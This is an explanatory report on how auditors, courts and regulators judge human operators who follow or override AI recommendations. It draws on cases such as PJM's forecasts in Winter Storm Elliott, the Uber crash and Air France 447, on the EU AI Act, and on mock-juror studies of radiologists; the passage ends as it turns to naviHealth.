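# Auditing Human Decisions Made With AI Advice: What the System Recommended and Whether Overriding It Was Reasonable

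## What does an auditor ask about a decision made with AI advice?

In many kinds of work, a computer system now recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. Power-grid dispatchers, doctors, pilots, judges, child welfare caseworkers and benefits officials make some of their decisions this way. An auditor reviews such a decision afterwards to establish what the system recommended, what the person saw and did, and whether following or rejecting the advice was reasonable at the time.

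An invented case from a grid control room shows why these are separate questions. On a winter afternoon, a forecasting system predicts that electricity demand will peak at 10,000 megawatts (MW) that evening. The dispatcher on shift accepts the forecast, adds the usual margin and commits 10,800 MW of generation, meaning she tells power plants with that much capacity to stand ready. A cold front arrives early and demand reaches 11,300 MW. The control room has to buy emergency power and cut off some customers.

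The auditor first asks what the system recommended. Forecasting systems issue new figures through the day, so 10,000 MW may be one of several, and it may have come with a range that reached 11,500 MW. The auditor also asks what the dispatcher saw, because her screen may have shown the single figure without the range. Next, the auditor needs to know what she did and whether the margin came from a fixed rule or her own judgement about the weather. The auditor can then ask whether her decision was reasonable, given the information, time and authority she had.

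Each of these questions breaks down into smaller ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for human oversight of AI that separates three conditions for noticing a problem: the relevant information was available, the person detected it, and the person interpreted it correctly. A dispatcher who never received the range is in a different position from one who had it on a second screen and did not look, or who looked and misread it. Under the framework, a person can intervene only if they have the authority and skill to do so and a workable alternative exists at that moment. If every spare plant needed twelve hours to start, a dispatcher who doubted the forecast would still have had nothing to commit.

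Many organisations may be unable to answer even the first question. An expert interviewed by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, judged that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's opinion, not a survey finding, but an auditor needs at least that information.

The case also leaves open who carries the risk of a bad forecast. The company that supplies the forecasting system is its **provider**, and the utility that uses it is the **deployer**. Grid organisations usually grade forecasts by their average percentage error, which a critic quoted by S&P Global called "wholly inappropriate" because the large errors cause the damage. A provider could meet a contractual target for average error over the year and still be badly wrong on the one evening that matters. If neither the contract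 nor the deployer's operating rules assign that risk to anyone, it is likely to fall on whoever was on shift.

### Advice and automatic action

**Decision support** is a system that recommends or ranks actions, or raises warnings, while a person makes the decision. The **operator** is the person who receives the recommendation and decides, such as a dispatcher, clinician, judge or caseworker. In the power industry the word can also mean the company that runs a grid, but here it always means the individual. **Acceptance** means the operator does what the system recommended. An **override** means the operator rejects, changes or ignores the recommendation.

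*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes systems that would give its control-room operators real-time insights and recommendations so that they can decide faster in critical moments. Such systems are attractive partly because they could examine scenarios that nobody examines now. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that a scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory told a US Energy Department summit in July 2026 that plausible grid scenarios can number in the billions, while operators evaluate only a handful. Software that works through far more of them may give better advice, but the operator cannot check that advice by repeating the analysis, which affects what an auditor can fairly expect of her.

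Other systems act by themselves. Examples in RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* include software that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings or moves electricity use to cheaper hours, and automatic control of wind turbines. When such a system makes a bad adjustment, there is no operator's decision to review, so an auditor reviews the work of the people who set its limits, tested it and switched it on.

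Whether a system is truly advisory depends on working conditions as well as design. If a system carries out its recommendation after ten seconds unless someone objects, an operator who needs a minute to assess each case has no real decision to make. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do it. An auditor therefore has to find out whether the operator was able to refuse the recommendation before judging whether she should have.

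### Right or wrong, followed or overridden

Advice can turn out right or wrong, and the operator can accept or override it. This gives four cases, shown here with examples from the control room.

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | Correct acceptance: the forecast is accurate and the dispatcher commits generation to match | Incorrect override: the forecast is accurate, but the dispatcher distrusts it and pays for plants that nobody needs |
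| **Advice wrong** | Incorrect acceptance: the forecast is too low and the dispatcher commits too little | Correct override: the forecast is too low and the dispatcher commits more than it calls for |

Good oversight has to limit both kinds of mistake. Gaube and colleagues call this appropriate reliance, meaning that people intervene when the output is wrong and trust the system when it works well. An operator who overrides every recommendation avoids accepting bad ones but also rejects all the good ones.

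**Automation bias** is the tendency to rely on a system's output more than its reliability warrants, which leads to incorrect acceptances. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act names this bias and requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of it and to disregard, override or reverse the output. **Algorithm aversion** is the tendency to reject a system's advice more than its reliability warrants, which leads to incorrect overrides. An auditor can't identify either bias from a single decision. For example, a dispatcher who accepts one bad forecast from a system that has been right for three years may have relied on it only as much as its reliability warranted.

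Auditors often begin with overrides, since these stand out in the records and may come with a written reason. An auditor who reviews only these will miss the wrong advice that operators followed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and that operators override 40 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones. An auditor who reviews all 60 overrides will find that two in three corrected an error, and may conclude that the operators are doing well. But the other 60 wrong recommendations are among the 940 that operators accepted, so the auditor has found only 20 of the 80 bad decisions. The auditor also can't tell that operators caught only 40% of the system's errors without knowing how many they accepted.

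Checking acceptances takes more work. In this example, a random sample of 100 acceptances would contain about six bad ones, and the auditor would need an independent way to recognise them. Waiting for complaints and accidents instead would reveal only the wrong advice that did visible harm.

### Reasonable and correct

The table sorts decisions by how they turned out. A **correct override** led to a better result than the recommendation would have. A **reasonable override** is one the operator could justify by what she knew or should have known at the time, however it turned out. The same distinction applies to acceptances.

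A decision's outcome doesn't reliably show whether the decision was reasonable, because operators decide under uncertainty. Suppose that keeping a spare plant ready for the evening costs $50,000 and would prevent a shortage that costs $2 million. On an ordinary evening the chance of a shortage is 1%, so the expected loss without the plant is $20,000. A dispatcher who accepts the forecast and goes without the plant has decided sensibly, though about one such evening in a hundred will still end in a shortage. On another evening, weather reports show a cold front nearby and the chance of a shortage is 20%, so the expected loss is $400,000. A dispatcher who goes without the plant that evening has decided badly, yet four times out of five there will be no shortage. An auditor who looked only at results would fault the first dispatcher when a shortage occurred and would usually approve the second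 dispatcher's decision.

**Hindsight bias**, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable after learning of it, makes the error hard to avoid. An auditor who knows that the cold front arrived early will find the warning signs in the file more easily than the dispatcher could have among everything else on her screens.

When Winter Storm Elliott hit the eastern United States in December 2022, the control room at PJM faced a situation close to the invented one. PJM runs the grid and the wholesale power market from New Jersey to Illinois. According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), its models forecast peak demand about 8% too low on 23 December and 9% too low on 24 December. The models had no precedent for such a steep fall in temperature over a holiday weekend. PJM's operators knew the forecast was uncertain and chose to carry much more capacity. For 23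 December, they expected to have about 155,750 MW of generation available for a forecast peak of about 127,000 MW.

Then many power plants failed, and at the morning peak on 24 December PJM was missing about 57,000 MW of its fleet. The forecast error was much smaller. Sotkiewicz, in a presentation on PJM's performance, lists PJM's forecast for 8:00 that day, made at 5:45 the previous morning, as 119,745 MW. That was 8.62% too low, a miss of more than 10,000 MW. PJM kept the power on throughout, as the American Public Power Association reported, but it had to use several emergency procedures and ask the public to cut consumption.

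PJM says its operators were suitably cautious about a wrong forecast and that the emergency had another cause. An auditor would want to test that account, because PJM was describing its own conduct and some plant owners had suggested a link between the low forecast and the outages. PJM accepted that a low day-ahead forecast can leave slow-starting plants unscheduled, and put the amount at about 3,000 MW, but replied that the forecast did not make generators perform badly. On these figures, the reply is persuasive for most of the shortfall but does not explain the 3,000 MW.

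The episode is also hard to place in the table, because PJM's operators scheduled more generation than the load forecast called for without replacing the forecast with their own number. If the auditor treats the forecast as the recommendation, the operators accepted it and added a margin, but if the recommendation is a schedule built to match the forecast, they overrode it. The auditor has to decide which one to treat as the recommendation before counting anything.

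### Who audits, and for what purpose

Internal auditors work for the deployer and mostly want to learn. Staff from a human performance programme led PJM's (2023) review of the storm, and the programme's goals include making human error less frequent and sharing lessons from past events. Near misses and successful overrides are as useful for learning as accidents.

Hospitals have similar reviewers. Gaube and colleagues give an example in which an AI tool flags possible bleeding in head scans and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, while a clinical safety officer checks whether the tool's performance declines over time. The senior radiologist can discover that a colleague misread one scan, but the safety officer is more likely to notice a slow fall in accuracy across thousands of scans.

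Accident investigators look for the causes of a serious event across several organisations. After Winter Storm Elliott, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, announced a joint investigation into how the power system had performed. International aviation rules make prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation and exclude apportioning blame.

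Regulators check compliance, and several have only recently begun to ask where utilities use AI. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to file reports on the technology twice a year, the first within 60 days. The regulators' reason, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026), is that using AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure. In Connecticut, the attorney general and the consumer counsel have petitioned the state's utility regulator for a similar inquiry. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that their request covers each AI system and the level of human oversight over it. Regulators can learn from such inventories which systems exist, but the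 inventories do not yet cover individual decisions.

When regulators do examine a decision, the argument can shift from whether it was reasonable to how it turned out. This happened in a case that did not involve AI advice. After the same storm, Kentucky Power had to justify to its state regulator why it had bought part of its electricity on the spot market, where prices had soared. In its *KPCO Response to Show Cause Order*, the company called the decision prudent and added that customers had still paid less overall than if it had fully hedged for the winter. If the figures hold, the saving is evidence that the decision was correct, but whether it was prudent depends on what the company knew about prices and risks at the time.

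Courts decide who is liable, and they usually review a decision because someone claims it caused harm. The judge or jury therefore knows about the bad outcome from the start, which makes hindsight bias especially likely. The prospect of a lawsuit can also affect the evidence that other auditors rely on. An operator who expects her written reasons to be used in court has cause to write fewer of them or to write them defensively, so an internal reviewer who wants to learn from her doubts about the forecast may find no record of them.

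## Who answers for a decision that an AI recommended?

Organisations often keep a person in charge of the final decision so that someone will answer for it. Answering can mean explaining the decision to a reviewer, taking moral blame for it or facing a legal penalty. A utility dispatcher who accepted a bad AI forecast will usually have to explain her decision. Whether she also deserves blame depends on how much she controlled and understood. Legal liability depends on the duties the law gives her, her employer and the company that supplied the forecast.

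### Control and understanding

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, and *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies them to people who oversee automated systems. The **causal condition** requires that the person caused or contributed to the outcome. The **epistemic condition** requires that she understood the situation well enough to see why the harm might occur and how to prevent it.

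A recommendation can weaken the causal condition even when the operator keeps her formal authority. Suppose the dispatcher in the invented case reached her figure by adding a fixed margin to the forecast, so that any colleague on the same shift would have entered the same figure. She still contributed to the outcome, because she could have refused, but her contribution gets smaller as refusing gets harder. Refusing is harder if her screen has no field for a different number, if a supervisor has to approve every departure from the forecast, or if managers criticise staff who depart from it.

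The epistemic condition is harder to meet because the dispatcher sees a result without the data and calculations behind it. She may not know that the system has no precedent for a temperature drop like tonight's. If the forecasts have been good for years, she may also have stopped making her own rough estimates, leaving her nothing to compare the system's forecast with.

Ignorance doesn't excuse a dispatcher who could easily have looked up the forecast range. If the system never showed it to her, whoever designed or configured the display bears some responsibility. A dispatcher who receives an accurate range and a note on when the forecast tends to fail knows more than one who works without any system, so a reviewer can reasonably expect more of her.

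### An experiment with a simulated drone

Faas and colleagues tested how people's sense of responsibility changes when a support system narrows their options. They analysed data from 274 participants recruited online to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant had to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. One group could select any of the six. For the other groups, the interface left only four, two or one available, and greyed out the others and presented them as unsafe. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

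Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible for a crash than those in every other group. They also felt they had done less to cause it and had known less about it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, so having even two options was enough to sustain a sense of responsibility.

Accuracy followed the same pattern. The single-action group made better decisions than the others, but cutting the options from six to two did not significantly improve decisions. The support therefore helped only when it left people no meaningful choice. Faas and colleagues ask whether requiring human oversight makes sense in such a design, since the person adds little to safety and feels less responsible for the result.

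Participants could reject every action but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejection could not get the drone out of trouble. Faas and colleagues call this option a pseudo-choice.

The single-action group felt less responsible, but all groups judged the developer about equally responsible. The results for the AI system are less clear, because the paper's abstract describes no change across groups while its results section reports a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups. If operators at work react the same way, some will feel that a decision isn't theirs without thinking it is the developer's either. The questionnaire had no question about the deployer, which would be the obvious party to hold responsible in most workplaces.

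The participants were lay people with nothing real at stake, and they rated their own feelings on a seven-point scale. People can feel less responsible than they are, as the last trial illustrates. Every action in that trial led to a crash, because the researchers wanted all participants to experience one. Participants with several options still felt more responsible than those with one, even though nobody could have prevented the crash.

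Part of that difference may have been deserved. In the first nine trials, the support system always left the correct action available. Participants with several options could still pick a wrong one, and did so more often than the single-action group, so they had probably caused more crashes before they filled in the questionnaire. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of having a choice. It also provides little evidence about support systems that remove the correct action and leave a wrong one, as a real system sometimes will.

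An operator's account of how responsible she felt is therefore weak evidence of how much control she had. An auditor learns more by finding out which other actions she could have chosen and whether any would have worked.

### The moral crumple zone

Journalists, managers and investigators can also misjudge how much control an operator had. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who are blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had only limited control over it. Elish compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Her cases do not involve AI advice, but in each, a person working with automation had formal authority when things went wrong.

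The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania included something close to an override. After a cooling failure, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The automatic safety system started extra pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the pumps, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

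Switching off the pumps was an incorrect override because it turned a potentially minor incident into a major accident. The override may still have been reasonable, because the operators' readings supported it. Newspapers mostly blamed human error, but Elish draws attention to the people who designed the control room and to the managers who kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

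The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had more control. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, but she also describes how the instruments misled them. When the nose was too high, the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus already knew of a problem with the sensors icing and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

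After the 2009 Rio-Paris crash, French accident investigators concentrated on the crew, but in May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. The court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that the prosecution case rested on poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor faults. A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown that such failings caused the crash. Both companies have said they will appeal, and Airbus (2026) objects that the conviction contradicts the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case.

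The court's wording assigns the pilots no responsibility. That is hard to reconcile with the view that they could have recovered, unless their training explains why they didn't. Poor training is a plausible explanation, because two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they fly by hand.

The case for blaming the person is stronger in the 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, which killed a pedestrian. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and she looked up about one second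 before impact. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, from roughly 110 metres away. A driver watching the road might not have seen the pedestrian that early, but would probably have had more than a second to react. Police called the crash "entirely avoidable" (Insurance Journal, 2019).

Uber also had control, through decisions it made long before that evening. Its software never recognised the pedestrian as a pedestrian, and its engineers had ruled out emergency braking by the system, leaving that to the operator. The NTSB listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing causes, along with its failure to deal with complacency, the loss of vigilance that sets in when a system usually works. Uber could have foreseen that problem. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes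 an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a partly automated car drive straight into an object. The operator's fault does not reduce Uber's, because each could have prevented the death by acting differently. Arizona prosecutors nevertheless said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable.

An auditor can test whether blame is fair by imagining an attentive, competent person in the operator's place, with the same displays, time and options. Blaming the operator is unfair if that person would probably have done the same, as at Three Mile Island, but deserved if they would have acted differently, as in the Uber car, because the operator had real control. Flight 447 is harder to judge, because a better-trained crew would probably have recovered and the airline was responsible for the training. Whatever the answer, the auditor still has to ask what the provider and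 the deployer could have changed beforehand.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already traced the problem to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has examined the causes. She studied public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, through a few famous accidents, so her work does not show how often operators take blame unfairly. But it gives auditors a reason to distrust the first explanation after an accident.

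### How the EU's AI Act divides the duties

Legislators have divided legal duties among the three parties in quite different ways. The table compares two articles of the AI Act with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and an Arizona law on health insurance.

| Rule | Provider | Deployer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 14** | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and remain aware of automation bias | Carry out oversight measures that the provider has identified for it | Has the power to disregard, override or reverse the output |
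| **AI Act, Article 26(2)** | No duty | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | No duty |
| **GDPR, Article 22** | Usually no duty if it only supplies software, but the rule can apply if it produces scores about people | Avoid fully automated decisions about people unless an exception applies | No duty |
| **Arizona HB 2175** | No specific duty | Have a medical director review each denial on grounds of medical necessity | The medical director must use independent medical judgement |

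Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stop it safely. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border work.

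Article 14 of the AI Act gives the operator the means to refuse a recommendation but does not oblige her to use them well. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose and support her. Under the Act, a deployer can be an individual or an organisation, so a self-employed doctor who buys a diagnostic tool could have the deployer's duties and also make the decisions.

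Some advisory systems fall outside these rules. A provider can classify its own system as not high-risk, even in a listed area, if it judges that the system poses no significant risk and meets one of several conditions. One condition covers systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too heavily on such a system whatever its provider intended.

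*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also narrowed the EU's definition of a "safety component", on which the classification of some systems depends. The new definition excludes systems that a provider intends solely for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation or service efficiency. A demand forecast sold as an efficiency tool might therefore fall outside Articles 14 and 26, even if dispatchers depend on it to prevent blackouts.

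The same regulation postponed the duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The postponement covers both articles because, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it applies to all of sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter III. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows a separate transitional deadline of August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. An auditor reviewing a decision made in 2026 can use the two articles as a guide to good practice, but can't fault the provider or deployer for breaching them.

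The EU has softened a broader duty on staff training. The original AI Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. This makes it harder to hold a deployer accountable under that rule when an operator didn't understand the system.

### Fault for automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for giving the explicit duty on automation bias to the provider alone. The bias arises when the deployer's staff use the system, and the deployer controls many of its causes, including workload, training and the working environment. The provider can design a clear interface and write honest instructions, but it can't stop a hospital from giving each radiologist twice as many scans. Article 26(2), which covers the deployer, does not mention the bias.

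Suppose a caseworker accepts a wrong risk score without checking it. The provider shows the auditor a warning in the manual, and the deployer shows a training certificate. Each can claim to have met its duty, and neither article specifies which of them is at fault if the warning and the training made no difference.

Proving that bias affected the decision would also be hard, because a single decision rarely reveals bias and repeating the caseworker's task as an experiment would be expensive. The reviewer also needs to know the right answer.

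Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this last problem with a recruitment system. Its provider promises that the selection rate for any minority group will be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The system then selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised 80%. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not depend on the provider's threshold. The parties can't agree that the recruiter relied too much on the output unless they agree that the output was wrong.

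Laux and Ruschemeier respond to their own criticism by reading Articles 14 and 26(2) together. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so in their view a warning that changes nothing does not satisfy it. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to provide the "necessary" training and support, which they argue includes making staff aware of automation bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes. Under this reading, the provider would be responsible for a misleading display, while the deployer would be responsible for an impossible workload. They also want the EU's harmonised standards, the technical specifications that help companies comply with the Act, to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

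This reading is sensible, but Laux and Ruschemeier present it only as plausible. The standards are also late, and the EU gave their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Even if courts adopt the reading, it would establish who had a duty but not whether bias caused a particular decision. To determine that, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what information operators received and when they made their decisions.

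An auditor who can't prove what a caseworker was thinking can still ask whether the working conditions made over-reliance likely. Evidence of an impossible workload can show that the deployer failed in its duty, but not that the caseworker would have caught the error with more time.

A stricter duty could also have drawbacks. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a provider required to prevent only over-reliance has an incentive to make operators doubt the system too much. The incorrect overrides would then harm the deployer and the people affected by its decisions.

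### Scores that others rely on

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions about people that use their personal data, unless a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has consented. The article matters to loan officers and benefits officials rather than grid dispatchers, because a demand forecast is not a decision about an individual.

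An organisation might try to avoid the prohibition by having an employee approve each result. The EU Court of Justice limited that defence in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. Laux and Ruschemeier summarise the test as whether the lender's final decision rested decisively on the automated score. If it did, the decision counts as automated even if someone at the lender had real power to decide otherwise. The rule can therefore apply to the company that produces the score as well as the lender that uses it.

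In an invented example, a bank's staff refuse 990 of 1,000 applicants whose scores fall below a threshold. The staff may have examined each application and found that the score was usually right, so the refusal rate alone does not prove that the score determined the outcome. If they looked only at the score, it effectively did. The bank then has a problem under Article 22, although the individual loan officer has broken no duty under it.

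Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make what the GDPR treats as automated decisions. The AI Act concerns how the provider designs a system and how the deployer organises oversight, whereas the court considered the whole process of granting a loan. They add that it remains unclear how much human involvement is needed, and that it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a person really made the decision.

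### A named doctor's judgement

Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since July 2026, places a duty on an individual professional. Before a health insurer denies a claim or prior authorisation as medically unnecessary, a medical director must review the denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes these requirements. The article was produced by CureIS Healthcare, a vendor with a commercial interest in how health plans process claims.

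The law still allows software to gather data, apply rules and recommend a denial. The word "solely" also leaves room for heavy reliance on that recommendation, since a director who glances at the patient's file before agreeing has relied on something else as well. The requirement of independent judgement is more demanding, but harder to check. Both requirements apply only to denials, so a director who overrides the software to approve treatment does not need to meet them.

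Knight describes large health plans where an AI-assisted system may generate thousands of recommendations a day, and reviewers focus on the complex cases and approve the rest in batches. Arizona's rule forbids batch approval of the denials it covers, but individual review can be nearly as quick. A director who had to review 400 recommended denials in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each. She could open every file, as the law requires, and still have no time to form her own view. If a denial later proved wrong, she would be on record as having made the decision, although the insurer had set her workload.

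## Does overriding the system carry more blame than following it?

Reviewers can blame an operator for accepting bad advice or for rejecting good advice. If they blame her more for one of these mistakes, she has a reason to avoid that mistake that is unrelated to which decision is better. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where doctors have long faced lawsuits over their judgement and now also have to decide whether to follow a computer's recommendation.

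### AI advice and the standard of care

Under negligence law, a professional is liable if she injures someone by falling below the standard of care. The **standard of care** is what a competent practitioner in the same field would have done in the same circumstances. A doctor who gives the accepted treatment properly is not negligent just because the patient dies.

A court can treat an AI recommendation as evidence of what the doctor could have known. If the software marked a shadow on a scan, she will struggle to argue that nothing drew her attention to it, though she may have had good grounds for rejecting the warning. A doctor who followed a recommendation cannot use it as a defence if a competent colleague would have seen the danger. The standard of care depends on what competent practitioners do, so it could change as tools improve. If most practitioners come to rely on a tool, ignoring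 it might become negligent.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, examined what this rule means for doctors who receive AI advice. According to HealthExec's summary, they saw a heightened risk of a lawsuit when a patient is harmed after the doctor either rejects an AI recommendation for standard care or follows one for something unusual.

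Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 10 milligrams. A doctor who gives 20 takes a legal risk whether she is overriding the software or following it. If the software recommends 20 and she gives 10, she faces little legal risk, even if the higher dose would have saved the patient. On this analysis, the law penalises departures from usual care rather than overrides as such, so a doctor protects herself by following the software only when it recommends usual care.

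Price and colleagues thought this was a poor incentive. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they concluded that the "safest" legal use of medical AI was to confirm decisions doctors would have made anyway. Doctors would then have a legal reason to ignore a tool that is better than they are when it disagrees with them, as it sometimes will.

They also predicted that courts would probably accept reliance on AI as a defence for unusual treatment well before they held doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. If they are right, following the system will become legally safer before overriding it becomes legally riskier.

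Courts have published few rulings that test these predictions. Most malpractice claims settle or otherwise end before a verdict, and a settlement sets no precedent. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases.

### What mock jurors decided

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an online experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four scenarios, in which an AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every scenario, the doctor's decision harmed the patient, and participants judged whether the doctor was liable. The table compares the direction of the results, as reported in Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice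 liability*, with the 2019 analysis.

| AI recommended | Doctor's decision | Care given | Legal risk in the 2019 analysis | Mock jurors' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Accepts | Standard | Low | Accepting reduced the risk of liability |
| Standard care | Rejects | Nonstandard | High | Riskier than accepting |
| Nonstandard care | Accepts | Nonstandard | High | Rejecting would not have protected the doctor |
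| Nonstandard care | Rejects | Standard | Low | No protection from having rejected the advice |

The last two rows suggest that jurors gave the AI's recommendation some weight of its own. If they had cared only about normal practice, the doctor who gave standard care against the AI's advice should have been safer than the one who followed it, but she wasn't. This removes much of the legal protection that Price and colleagues expected a doctor to get from overriding unusual advice. The first two rows don't prove that jurors punish overrides, because the doctor who rejected standard advice also departed from normal practice.

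Radiology allows a cleaner comparison because the AI's output can change while the doctor's mistake stays the same. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers assigned participants to five versions of the story, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had flagged the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rates.

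Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist responsible if the AI had found what she missed, so wrongly overriding the AI drew more blame than wrongly following it. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* reports that 72.9% judged against the radiologist in a version where the AI had flagged the abnormality. AZmed sells AI for radiology and has a commercial interest in how the public reads such results, but the direction of the result matches Bernstein's own summary. He warned that missing something the AI had found could leave a radiologist worse off than missing it without any AI.

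Some of that extra blame is fair, because a warning gives a radiologist a reason to look again. The strength of that reason depends on how often the warnings are right. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants who learned the AI's error rates judged the radiologist less harshly. Suppose half of a tool's warnings are false alarms. Jurors who know this can see why a careful radiologist might dismiss one, but otherwise they have only seen the tool give a single, correct warning.

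The same team published a follow-up in *Nature Health* in March 2026. It tested whether the way a radiologist works with AI affects how jurors see her, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage. One group was told she had reviewed the scan once, and the other that she had reviewed it twice. Nearly 75% of the first group found that she had failed in her duty of care, compared with 53% of the second.

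The follow-up only partly replicates the earlier study. Its 75% is close to the earlier 72.9%, but its two groups differed in the number of reviews, so it could not repeat the comparison with a radiologist who had no AI. It showed that the blame for a failed override depends heavily on whether the operator appears to have taken care. However, a second review takes time, and it did not help this patient because the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether a second review would reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

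In all of these experiments, participants knew that the patient had come to harm, so hindsight bias may have increased the blame they assigned. They also judged short written cases alone, without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Both radiology studies concerned missed abnormalities, so they did not test how harshly jurors would judge a radiologist who followed a false warning and sent a healthy patient for a risky biopsy.

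The results can affect practice even if they don't predict real verdicts. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the follow-up, said in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that such information is vital to anyone deciding whether to buy an AI product, direct doctors to follow a certain workflow or settle a case. For example, if a hospital expects jurors to punish radiologists for ignoring AI warnings, it may tell its radiologists to ignore them less often.

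### Targets for agreeing with the algorithm

Most operators are unlikely to be sued, but an employer can penalise them directly for overriding the system. Former employees of naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth Group, say that naviHealth penalised overrides.

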